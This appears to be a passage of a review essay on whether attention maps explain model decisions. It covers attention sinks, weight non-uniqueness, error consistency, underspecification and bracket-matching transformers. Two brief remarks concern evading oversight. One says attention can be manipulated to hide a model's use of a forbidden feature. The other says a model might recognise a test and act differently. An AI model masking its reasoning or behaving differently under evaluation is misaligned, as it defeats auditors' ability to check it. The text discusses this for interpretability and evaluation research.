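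Their full results are less favourable to attention than this suggests. Another of their rival models for film reviews reached an average divergence of 0.615, near the maximum, and still scored 0.905. At least on this task, a model can classify reviews as well as the original with almost entirely different attention weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple classifier that sees each word on its own, and gave it attention weights from different sources. On film reviews, it scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with weights from the original recurrent model, whose attention had evidently picked out words that are informative even without their context. It scored only 0.700 with weights from a rival model trained to have very different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that ordinary attention has learned something meaningful,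 which seems right. But it also means that the rival classified reviews well while its attention was on unhelpful words. Attention can be made to hide a model's use of a forbidden feature.

The evidence supports part of each side's case. No paper in this exchange overturned the finding that attention correlates only weakly with other measures of importance in recurrent models. Different attention weights can still give the same answer, though in fewer cases than the first experiments suggested. But models trained in the ordinary way tend to put weight on informative words, so their attention is far from arbitrary.

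The rest of the disagreement is largely about whether an explanation must be faithful or only plausible. A second heat map doesn't undermine an explanation that only has to be plausible, but a faithful explanation requires evidence that the highlighted words produced the answer, and the weights alone don't provide it. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say their results should give pause to anyone who expects attention to provide "one true, faithful interpretation".

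### Many weightings, one output

The 2019 experiments used recurrent models, but a related algebraic argument applies to transformers. An attention head outputs the weighted average of its values, Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, and different weights can produce the same average. For example, if three positions hold the values 1, 2 and 3, the head outputs 2 whether it puts all its weight on the second position or splits it equally between the first and third.

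| Weights | Output for values 1, 2, 3 | Output for values 1, 2, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 2 | 5 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2 | 4 |

In the first case, all three weightings give 2. One heat map would highlight the outer positions, another the middle one, and the third all positions equally, but later layers would receive the same number from each weighting.

The reason is that one can add any multiple of (1, −2, 1) to the weights without changing the output, provided no weight becomes negative. The three numbers add up to 0, so the weights still add up to 1. Multiplied by the values 1, 2 and 3, they give 1 − 4 + 3 = 0, so the average stays the same.

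*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved the general version. Suppose the text has n positions and each value vⱼ is a vector of d numbers. A change δ in the weights has no effect on the head's output if Σⱼ δⱼvⱼ = 0, which gives d equations, one for each entry. The weights must also still add up to 1, which requires Σⱼ δⱼ = 0. With n unknowns and d + 1 equations, at least n − d − 1 independent changes satisfy them all. Softmax makes every weight greater than zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps the weights positive.

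Infinitely many weightings therefore give the same output whenever n is greater than d + 1. In BERT, an early transformer, each head's values have 64 entries, so this happens with 66 or more tokens. At 512 tokens, the weights can change in at least 447 independent directions without affecting the output. They can change less when almost all the weight is on one position, because the other weights are then close to zero and can hardly fall.

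The right-hand column of the table shows the limit of this argument. When the last value becomes 9, the three weightings give 5, 2 and 4. Which changes to the weights leave the output the same depends on the values, and the values depend on the text. Two heads with the same output on one input may therefore differ on the next. This makes non-uniqueness a strong objection to explaining a single answer with a single heat map, but a weaker objection to a pattern that holds over many varied inputs, which is what supporters of attention agreement usually mean.

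Brunner and colleagues also proposed a way to remove the part of the weights that has no effect, and they call what is left "effective attention". For the values 1, 2 and 3, all three weightings in the table reduce to (1/7, 2/7, 3/7), which again gives 2. In BERT, raw and effective attention were identical for texts shorter than 64 tokens and became less similar as texts grew longer. In the middle layers, raw attention peaked on the marker that separates sentences, and this peak disappeared in effective attention.

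However, effective attention is not clearly a better heat map. Its weights can be negative and need not add up to 1. In the toy example they are proportional to the values, so they no longer show which position the head selected. They are most useful for checking whether a large raw weight could have affected the output at all.

In a 2021 reply, *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues question, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did, whether the model could have produced the alternative weights. They point out that a head computes its weights from queries and keys, which limits the weights it can produce. If each key has 64 entries, the table of scores for every pair of positions has a rank of at most 64, so at most 64 of its rows can vary independently and the rest are combinations of those rows.

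Bhardwaj and colleagues tested how much this matters on film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, building 1,000 alternative sets of weights for each review by following the earlier proof. The head could not have produced any of them, because each needed a table of scores with a higher rank than the head allows. Random alternatives don't cover every possibility, and the researchers still conclude that attention weights are not guaranteed to be unique. But there is less freedom to change the weights than the count of equations suggests, and it shrinks further as the keys get smaller. Smaller keys did not reduce accuracy in their small classifiers, which scored 88.4% on film reviews with one-number keys and 80.3% with 64-number keys. They suspect that harder tasks would need larger keys.

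### Attention sinks

The non-uniqueness argument applies to any current transformer layer with ordinary softmax attention, if the text is long enough. The 2019 experiments apply less directly. Serrano and Smith warned that models with many heads and layers might behave differently, and current language models have hundreds or thousands of heads.

Each layer of a transformer mixes information between positions, which is the suspected cause of the trouble in recurrent models. A weight in a late layer therefore falls on a vector that already combines many words. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to measure this mixing in BERT. A word's contribution to its own position fell from layer to layer, although it usually remained the largest single contribution. Labelling a late attention map with the original words is somewhat misleading, but not meaningless.

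Large language models raise a problem that the 2019 studies did not examine. Many of their heads put most of their weight on an attention sink, a position that has little to do with the question and is usually the first token. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that 46% of heads in the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.8. The share was 73% in the model with 70 billion parameters and 78% in the one with 405 billion.

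According to *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), sinks persist even in sequences of random tokens. In Llama-2-7B, the weight on the first token is low in the earliest layers and jumps at around layer 2, just as the vector at that position becomes much larger.

A common explanation is that a sink gives a head somewhere to put its weight when no other token is relevant. If the value at that position is close to zero, the head's output is close to zero too. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, which has a large value. Otherwise, the head attends to the first token, which has the smallest value. An attention map would therefore show heavy weight on the first token when the head contributes least.

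Sinks can still be important to the model. Barbero and colleagues argue that they stop information from different words from mixing too much as it passes through many layers. When they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, the effect spread much further if the prompt lacked the start marker that serves as the sink. They also trained small models with this marker always first. Removing it afterwards eliminated the sink and made predictions much worse, raising the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The weight on the first token therefore affects the answer, even though that token is not evidence for it. The size of the effect depends on the kind of model. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which hiding the main sinks did little harm to models that generate text by filling in masked words over several rounds.

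Attention sinks can remain in a heat map even after the first token is left out. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes further sinks in DeepSeek-14B, for example at positions 1,120 and 2,768 of a long text. These tokens behaved normally up to layer 22 and then became sinks. Someone reading the heat map of a long document could easily mistake one of them for a passage that influenced the answer.

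Not all sinks have the same function. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, found that vision transformers have two kinds of sink, which look alike in an attention map. The first kind has a very small value, so heads that attend to it add almost nothing. The second has a value of normal size, and heads that attend to it add nearly the same vector to every part of the image. Setting the small values to zero hardly changed the model's final representation of the image, while setting the normal-sized values to zero changed it substantially. Replacing the normal-sized values with those of sinks from a different image had a much smaller effect than setting them to zero, so even this second kind of sink seems to carry little information about the particular image.

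In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways to identify heads that do nothing in language models. They set the outputs of the suspected heads to zero while 14 models took a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On average, they could switch off more than 12% of the heads and keep accuracy within one percentage point of the original. The most reliable sign of an inactive head was a small output compared with other heads in its layer. A high weight on the first token was less reliable and missed more than 7% of inactive heads on average, because a head can also spread its attention over several positions whose values are all small. They recalculated which heads to switch off for every input, so a head that does nothing on one question may be active on the next.

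Sinks strengthen the case against reading raw attention maps, and their effect grows with model size, at least within the Llama 3.1 family. The correction Maiorca and colleagues applied accounts for the size of the values and can remove many of the bright spots that contribute nothing. But it doesn't show whether the positions that do contribute affected the answer.

### Changing attention in current models

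Two studies from 2026 tested more directly whether attention affects behaviour in current kinds of transformer. Other experiments had suggested that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks help models keep track of context. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of these tokens in small language models of up to 3.2 billion parameters, which raised the attention on them by 16% to 24%. The increase made no difference to the behaviour of GPT-2 or the smaller of two Llama 3.2 models, possibly harmed the larger one, and had mixed effects on OPT-1.3B that roughly cancelled out.

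Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens contribute through the information stored at their positions and that the amount of attention they receive matters little. Their evidence that the amount matters little is thin. They raised the average weight in OPT-1.3B by 16%, but this was only a change from 0.0113 to 0.0131. They confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions away, although they tested behaviour at distances of 40 to 90. They also changed every head in the same way, so useful effects in some heads may have offset harmful effects in others.

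In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) studied individual heads in four models, using translations in which an ambiguous word depends on its context. They covered 50 linguistic phenomena. Some heads improved the translation when they attended more to the relevant words, and a few of these helped with several phenomena. But a head's average attention to a relation between words did not necessarily correlate with the model's performance. Maka and colleagues take this as a sign that several heads can perform the same function. A head's attention can therefore affect the answer even when its average level is a poor measure of that effect.

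### Learning which heads to trust

If heads differ this much, averaging them all is a poor way to find out what a model used. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) demonstrate a better method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They count a sentence or word as influential if removing it makes the model's original answer much less probable. Earlier work had found that attention identifies influential passages accurately in some models and very badly in others.

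In one example, the model Phi-3.5-mini read a report on an American football game and answered a question about the length of a certain player's shortest field goal. It correctly answered 21 yards and listed all three of the player's field goals. One head in layer 19 attended strongly to the three distances, 27, 21 and 25, while two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the report. A plain average counts all three heads equally.

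Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead learn a coefficient θₕ for each head h in the model. The influence score of a passage s is

score(s) = Σₕ θₕ Aₕ(s),

where Aₕ(s) is the total attention that head h gives to the passage, averaged over the words of the answer. To find the coefficients, they remove random parts of many training texts, record how the probability of the answer changes and choose the values of θₕ that best predict these changes. Suppose one head gives a passage 0.6 of its attention and another gives it 0.1. With coefficients of 2 and 0 the passage scores 1.2, and the second head's attention makes no difference however high it is.

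After this training, scoring a new text requires no further removals. The scores were about as accurate as those of methods that remove parts of every new text many times, and they took several times less computation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to cut less important passages from the material given to a model, which improved its answers to questions that draw on several documents.

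*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) takes a similar approach with a single head, chosen from a circuit, a small group of components that together perform a task in the model. In the language model Vicuna, one head in the circuit attended almost exclusively to the words of the answer in the source text. Other heads in the same circuit also attended to other words, so a head can belong to the circuit without its attention clearly showing where the answer is.

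These results count against the strongest version of the critics' view. Attention weights contain information about what a model used, and the right combination of heads can recover much of it. But researchers needed interventions to find that combination, and the coefficients are specific to the model they studied.

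## The view that only behaviour matters

On one view, a model's safety depends only on what it does. If a model gives a patient the wrong diagnosis, the harm is the same whichever words or pixels the model attended to. Two models that gave the same output for every possible input would do the same good and harm, so neither could be safer, however different their attention. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting procedures that work differently but always return the same sorted list.

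Some differences in attention do look harmless in this way, because they occur between models that perform alike. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compares copies of Pythia-14M, a tiny language model, trained on the same text in the same order but from different random starting weights. The copies learned to interpret ambiguous words at much the same pace, but the attention heads that mattered most for this were in different layers.

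The view also has practical advantages. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that researchers can compare outputs even when a company keeps a model's weights secret, and that outputs are easier to interpret than noisy internal signals. An auditor who doubts a model can test it more widely without drawing heat maps, for example by using X-rays with the hospital tag cropped out.

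The argument about identical models is sound as long as neither model changes, although further training could affect them differently. But nobody can observe a model's output for every input. Auditors mostly see test scores, and equal scores are much weaker evidence than equal behaviour.

### The same score from different answers

Two models that each score 90% may be right on the same items or differ on as much as 20% of the test. In *EVIDIAL*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a real example of equal scores from different answers. They gave three small commercial models 87 cases, each consisting of a clinical interview and one symptom of depression, such as disturbed sleep. The models had to judge whether the person had the symptom, but could decline to answer. The researchers counted an answer as right if it matched the person's score on a standard depression scale. All three models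 got 52 right.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-plus | 52 | 17 | 18 | 75.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 52 | 30 | 5 | 63.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 52 | 31 | 4 | 62.7% |

The models were both right on only 42 cases, and at least one was right on 64. GPT-5-mini gave nearly twice as many wrong answers as Qwen-plus, which declined to answer more often. A clinic would probably care more about this difference than about the 52 they had in common.

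Xu and colleagues also checked whether each interview contained enough evidence for the answer. Of the 42 cases that all three models got right, only 8 had enough evidence. In 28 the evidence was partial or absent, and in 6 it was sufficient for the opposite answer. If an interview never mentions sleep and the person's recorded score shows no sleep problem, a model that answers "no sleep disturbance" is marked correct even though the interview contains no evidence for that answer.

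This doesn't show that the models ignored the evidence. Of the 2,744 cases in the full collection, 82.8% lack sufficient evidence, and about the same share of each model's correct answers came from such cases. The models usually didn't have sufficient evidence to use. The judgements about evidence are also imperfect, because the researchers derived them from the votes of other language models. On a sample of 120 cases, these judgements matched those of human annotators 76.5% of the time. But when the researchers rescored the models against the human judgements, the average share of correct answers without support, across all models and prompts, fell only from 81.8% to 79.1%.

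Supporters of the behavioural view can cite this study, since Xu and colleagues found the problem by comparing answers with interviews and never looked inside a model. The remedy is a better test, with cases that the interview settles and credit for declining to answer when it doesn't. Telling the models to answer only if the interview contained enough information was less effective. They answered between 35% and 68% of the cases, and at least 69% of their correct answers still lacked support.

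### Errors shared beyond chance

Counting the items on which two models are both right or both wrong is a better comparison than setting their scores side by side, but accurate models agree often by luck alone. If two models have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the share of items on which they are both right or both wrong should be about

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

For two models with 90% accuracy, this is 0.81 + 0.01, or 0.82. Geirhos and colleagues therefore measure how far the observed share, c_obs, exceeds this, as a fraction of the most it could:

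κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

They call the result error consistency. The table shows how it changes for two models that each miss 10 items out of 100.

| Errors in common | Items both right or both wrong | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 5 | 90 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 82 | 0 |
| 0 | 80 | −0.11 |

Two systems that use the same method should find the same items hard, so a κ near zero is evidence that they use different methods. A high κ doesn't establish that they use the same method, as the sorting procedures show. Geirhos and colleagues found that the image classifiers of the time agreed with one another in their errors more than people did. On line drawings, and on pictures that gave one object the texture of another, the classifiers' errors agreed with people's hardly more than chance predicts. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) added the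 confidence intervals that earlier reports lacked. The gap between people and machines remained, but many reported differences between vision models were too small to distinguish from noise.

Error consistency also counts two models as agreeing when both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. Goel and colleagues replace it with a measure based on the probability that two models would pick the same option. If both models get everything right, c_exp is 1 and the formula for error consistency divides zero by zero, so the test can't be used to find differences between them.

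A wider test could miss the faults that most models share if a language model marks the answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on a large set of questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, and Goel and colleagues found the same trend. Evaluators often use one language model to mark another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct.

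### Comparing models' errors with people's

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used shared errors to compare 20 vision-language models with people. In 35,136 trials, 153 people answered questions about pictures. They saw each picture either for 80 milliseconds, which is generally too short for an eye movement, or for as long as they liked, and they read the question either before or after seeing the picture. The main comparison covered 960 questions with two possible answers. People got 67% right when they glimpsed the picture before reading the question, and 81% when they read the question first and took their time. Thirteen of the models beat the first score, but only six beat the second.

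For each way of viewing, the researchers took the majority's answer to every question and counted the questions that only the model or only the majority got right. They divided this count by the number expected if the model's errors were random, which gives a disagreement ratio of roughly 1 − κ. For example, with the people who had a glimpse, random errors would have made a model called SigLIP disagree with the majority on about 430 questions. It disagreed on about 370, a ratio of 0.87.

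Six of the models were dual encoders, which process the picture and the question separately and then compare the results. All six made errors closest to those of people who had only a glimpse of the picture, though for one model the closest match was people who had also read the question first. The other 14 models were autoregressive, which means they read the picture and question together and write an answer piece by piece. Eight of these made errors closest to those of people who read the question first and took their time. Three were closest to people who took their time but read the question afterwards, and the three least accurate were closest to people who had only a glimpse.

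Lower accuracy explains most of the dual encoders' resemblance to people who had only a glimpse of the picture, so the resemblance does not show that these models glance at a picture while autoregressive models search it. Every dual encoder was less accurate (57% to 64%) than every autoregressive model (66% to 94%), and a weaker model may resemble people who had a glimpse simply because both miss more questions. To check this, Kang and colleagues shuffled each model's correct answers among questions that people found about equally hard. Accuracy did not explain the results of nine autoregressive models, including all the strongest, whose errors were closer to those of people who searched the picture than expected from their accuracy.

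The researchers also formed 16 pairs, each with one model of each type, and dropped questions until both models in a pair were equally accurate. The autoregressive model then matched the people who searched best in only 6 pairs, and the dual encoder did so in none. Models of the two types therefore seem to miss different questions even at equal accuracy, though the difference is modest. Kang and colleagues describe the match as a similarity in which questions models and people miss, and say that it isn't evidence of a shared mechanism.

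Models can closely match people's error rates and still behave very differently. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, asked 1,250 people and three models whether a picture of 4 to 256 objects contained a solid yellow square or, in scenes with depth, a solid yellow cube. The nine kinds of search ranged from very easy, where all the other objects were blue circles, to very hard, where the other objects shared the target's colour, shape or texture. Each kind was tested with and without depth, and across these 18 conditions the models' average error rates had a rank correlation of 0.82 with people's.

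These averages combine pictures that contain the target with pictures that don't. A model that always answers "absent" and a model that guesses would both get half of them wrong. In the hardest search with depth, the models were nearly perfect when there was no yellow cube but missed it up to 79% of the time when there was one. In another difficult search, they tended to answer "present" whether or not the target was there. People didn't default to one answer like this. When the target was absent, they took longer in all but the easiest searches and made fewer mistakes than when it was present. Anyone using such a model to look for tumours would need to know whether its errors are misses or false alarms, and they couldn't tell that from a correlation of 0.82.

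Zhang and colleagues tested only small Google models, which they accessed in August 2025 and ran without step-by-step reasoning. Current models may do much better, but the problem with averaging over present and absent targets doesn't depend on the model.

### Copies that differ only outside the test

Comparing answers item by item would have exposed the differences in these studies, but not the difference that McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the items on average.

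HANS is a test designed to catch models that rely on shared words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies only on shared words will judge that it does. On sentences like these, with subject and object swapped, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best copy was mediocre. But the copies that always fell for the shortcut scored about the same on the standard test as those that often avoided it.

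D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, replicated this result and found that random choices in BERT's initial training matter too. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the ordinary test but may behave differently elsewhere. Which copy fails then depends on chance. Flawed training data that teaches every copy the same shortcut is a separate problem, and should make all the copies fail alike.

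They found the problem in every application they studied. Fifty copies of an image classifier had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the original images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

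D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera not represented in the training data. Accuracy varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test. Two copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities of disease for the four familiar cameras, but their reliability differed clearly on the new one. Only 287 photographs came from the new camera, but chance would not easily explain the extra variation in accuracy.

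More recently, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reported an effect of chance on a measure of safety. Copies of a small Llama model received the same further training with different random seeds. In the most extreme case, one copy had a harmfulness score of 0.73 and another had a score of 0.82.

Some gaps between copies are mostly luck. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs of the smaller version of BERT. The 15% of copies that did best on one set of examples were only 0.09 percentage points better than average on another set of the same kind, so most of their lead was luck. Luck of this sort can't account for a range from 0% to 66%.

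D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a model on specific changes it is likely to meet in use. The behavioural view calls for this kind of wider testing, but testers must still decide how wide to make it. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, trained language models of up to 32 billion parameters on a small number of sentence pairs and then tested them on seven other collections. One model scored 86.0% on one collection and 49.7%, no better than guessing, on another. HANS remained difficult, with a best average score of 66.7%.

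Boglioni and colleagues also tested each model repeatedly during training. For every collection, they calculated how far the model's score was above or below what its ordinary test score predicted. A model that did better than predicted on one collection sometimes did better than predicted on another, and sometimes worse. The same two collections could show either pattern, depending on the model. Passing one hard test was therefore weak evidence that a model would pass another. They studied only one type of task and fairly old models, so current models' scores may be more consistent across tests.

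### What a wider test leaves out

No test can cover every condition. A model that recognises 50,000 different tokens could receive about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens. Testing a random sample can still show that failures are probably rare. If a model fails on one case in 1,000, its chance of passing 3,000 randomly drawn cases is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a model that passes them all probably fails less often than one time in 1,000. But this only applies to cases drawn in the same way as the test cases, and gives no assurance about images from a new type of camera. A failure rate just below one in 1,000 would also still mean thousands of failures a day for a model that answers millions of questions daily.

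The best argument for looking inside a model is that its internal computation may contain signs of how it will behave on inputs nobody has tried. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that small transformers' attention on ordinary inputs predicted which rule they would follow on unfamiliar ones. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that, among the 100 copies of BERT, those that did relatively well on HANS and those that failed badly lie in separate regions of the space of possible weights. The weights contained a difference that the standard test had missed, but the researchers still needed the HANS results to tell which group to trust.

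The same limit applies to attention. A difference like the one between the copies of Pythia-14M is informative only once someone has linked it to behaviour. Until then, it is mainly useful for choosing the next test. For example, the maps of the three smile detectors are a reason to try photographs of people in masks.

Supporters of the behavioural view can accept all of this, because the deciding evidence is still behaviour. Their position is weaker when nobody can run the decisive test, either because creating the conditions would be too dangerous or because the model might recognise the test and behave differently. Internal evidence would be most valuable in those cases, but also hardest to check, since there would be no trustworthy behaviour to compare it with.

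## The view that the whole computation must be tested

Supporters of this view accept that differences inside a model can matter even when its answers look fine, but they deny that an attention pattern shows which differences matter. The pattern shows where one head gathered information, but not what later layers did with it or whether the answer would have changed without it. To find out, researchers have to analyse the network as a whole or intervene in it.

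Two internal interventions are common. Ablation sets the output of a head or neuron to zero, as in the search for inactive heads. Patching replaces that output with the one from another prompt, as in the study of the ten Pythia copies. If the prompts differ in only one respect, as "The painting is North of Ali" and "The painting is South of Ali" do, and patching a head makes the model switch to the other prompt's answer, this shows that the head carried information about that difference.

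Neither method is fully reliable. Ablation can break a model in ways that reveal little about how it works, because later layers may never receive a zero from that head in normal use. Patching results depend on which second prompt the researchers choose. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that ablation and resampling, which replaces a neuron's activity with its activity on other inputs, gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

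### Matching brackets

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from a task with nested brackets that a simple program can do perfectly. In a correctly nested sequence such as "[()]", each closing bracket matches the most recent open bracket, so "([)]" is wrong. A program can keep a list of the open brackets and remove the last one whenever it closes. One might expect a transformer to do the equivalent by attending to the last open bracket. Earlier researchers had reported attention patterns of this kind and shown how to build a transformer that uses them.

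Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, tested whether ordinary training produces such patterns. They trained small transformers, with two layers and one head per layer, on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, which were of two types and nested up to four deep. The models then had to predict a closing bracket from everything before it. All got at least 97% right, but their attention typically did not follow the last open bracket.

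The patterns also varied with the random start. To compare two models, the researchers gave both the same 16 brackets, subtracted one table of attention weights from the other, squared the differences and added them up. Across 40 random starts, the average was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated patterns. Scores can go much higher than 2.85, because random patterns spread their weight thinly and so can't differ much. Two models that always put all their weight on a single position, but never the same one, would score about 30. In related experiments with three-layer models, the last-layer patterns differed by about 24 to 26 on sequences of 19 brackets, compared with 3.33 for random patterns.

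Wen and colleagues also trained models with uniform attention, which gives every available position the same weight. A heat map of such a model contains no information about which brackets match, yet these models got more than 99% right.

They can do this because the information they need is in the values instead of the weights. Suppose the first layer has computed each bracket's type and depth, and each combination has its own direction in the values. An opening bracket adds 1 in its direction, and the bracket that closes it subtracts 1. For the sequence "([]", the contributions are as follows.

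| Bracket | Round, depth 1 | Square, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ( | +1 | 0 |
| [ | 0 | +1 |
| ] | 0 | −1 |
| Total | +1 | 0 |

The square brackets cancel, and the total shows that a round bracket is still open. Uniform attention divides this total by the number of positions, but the network then rescales the result, so the information is not lost.

Wen and colleagues studied two-layer models whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. They proved that, under minor technical conditions, every such model that predicts perfectly at all lengths must satisfy what they call the balance condition, which requires a matched pair of brackets to cancel out whichever later bracket attends to them. The weights don't have to be equal. If an opening bracket gets three times the weight of its partner, the partner's value can be three times as large and point the opposite way. But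 the values stay the same when a different bracket attends to the pair, so the ratio of the weights must stay at three to one. Very different attention patterns can meet this condition, including uniform attention and some that look almost random.

A small imbalance does little harm on short sequences. Suppose each matched pair leaves behind 1% of the signal from an open bracket, always in the same direction. A sequence of 26 brackets contains at most 13 pairs, so the residue is at most 13% of that signal. After 200 pairs, the residue is twice as strong as the signal, and the model may no longer identify which bracket is open.

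The researchers tested this on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times as long as those in training. Models with a larger imbalance tended to do worse. They then trained models with a penalty for changing their predictions when a block of matched brackets was added to the start of a sequence. The penalty reduced the imbalance and improved accuracy on long sequences.

Like the 100 copies of BERT, these models scored similarly on the ordinary test and differently on a harder one. But here researchers could calculate a property of the computation, the model's balance, that indicated which models would fail. A person could not see this balance in a heat map, and how readable a pattern looked did not indicate the model's accuracy on the ordinary test.

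The evidence is narrower than this contrast suggests. The balance test used models with a restricted first layer, whose attention patterns differed by only 0.24 on average. The models whose patterns varied almost as much as random ones were a different group. When training sequences could end with brackets still open, imbalance no longer predicted accuracy on long sequences. The penalty still helped, which suggests that it may work partly in some other way.

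Readable attention patterns can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to copy a sequence of brackets, with more than 96% accuracy. In one layer its attention picked out closing brackets, and in another it never fell on one type of bracket. These patterns are no use for copying, though someone might take them for steps in a procedure. The model could copy without them because a transformer also carries each position's vector forward from layer to layer, bypassing attention.

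### Patterns that predict without causing

A different experiment with brackets challenges the view that only interventions are informative. Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to judge whether a sequence of brackets was correct. Every incorrect sequence in the training data had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could reach a perfect score by counting the brackets or by checking their nesting. All 270 models got at least 99% right on ordinary sequences. To see which rule each model had learned, the researchers then tested sequences such as "))((()", which have equal numbers of each bracket in the wrong order.

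Most models followed one rule or the other fairly consistently. A small group followed neither and judged unfamiliar sequences by their first bracket alone. They can't have relied on this method in ordinary sequences, where it would have given many wrong answers. Li and colleagues suspect that these models learned it early in training and later suppressed it only on familiar data.

The researchers looked for heads whose attention separated positions where more brackets had closed than opened so far, which breaks the nesting rule, from all other positions. They counted a head if it did this in at least 80% of the ordinary sequences that contained both kinds of position. Models with such a head usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar sequences, so an auditor could have made a good guess about untested behaviour from attention on ordinary data.

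Ablation would have suggested otherwise, because some of these heads worked against the nesting rule even though their presence predicted that a model would follow it. In a second experiment, 79 models learned to turn English statements into questions, and a similar attention pattern predicted which rule they would follow. Ablating the heads with that pattern did not change the models' behaviour on unfamiliar sentences. In the bracket models, the effect that ablating a head had on ordinary data was also only weakly related to the effect it had on unfamiliar data.

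Li and colleagues compare the pattern to a trace left by the model's procedure. Red hair, for instance, is linked to tolerance of painkillers, and a doctor could use the link without thinking that hair affects pain. This counts against a strict version of the view, in which only causes are worth knowing. But it doesn't show that a readable pattern explains an answer, and the link between pattern and procedure had to hold across many similar models before anyone could rely on it. An auditor with one unfamiliar model would have no such evidence. Li and colleagues found that one precisely defined pattern was more common in models that had learned a particular rule, which is compatible with Wen and colleagues' finding that models can solve the same task with very different patterns.

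### Two ways to add

The bracket models differed in ways that affected their answers on long sequences, but analysis of the whole network can also reveal differences that have no effect on the answers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small networks that add numbers as on a clock face, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, but with 59 hours instead of 12. Many of the networks placed the numbers around a circle and answered every question correctly, but they used the circle in different ways.

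Some networks used what the researchers call the Clock algorithm, which adds the angles of the two numbers. Others used the Pizza algorithm, which takes the point halfway between them. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. For inputs a and b, a candidate answer c and a number w that sets the spacing around the circle, the algorithms give these scores:

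Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For the right answer, c equals a + b, so the Clock score is always 1. The Pizza score depends on how far apart the two numbers are and falls towards zero when they are on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, but their sums are 8 and 10, so the Pizza algorithm can't distinguish these sums using only one circle. The networks solved this problem by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

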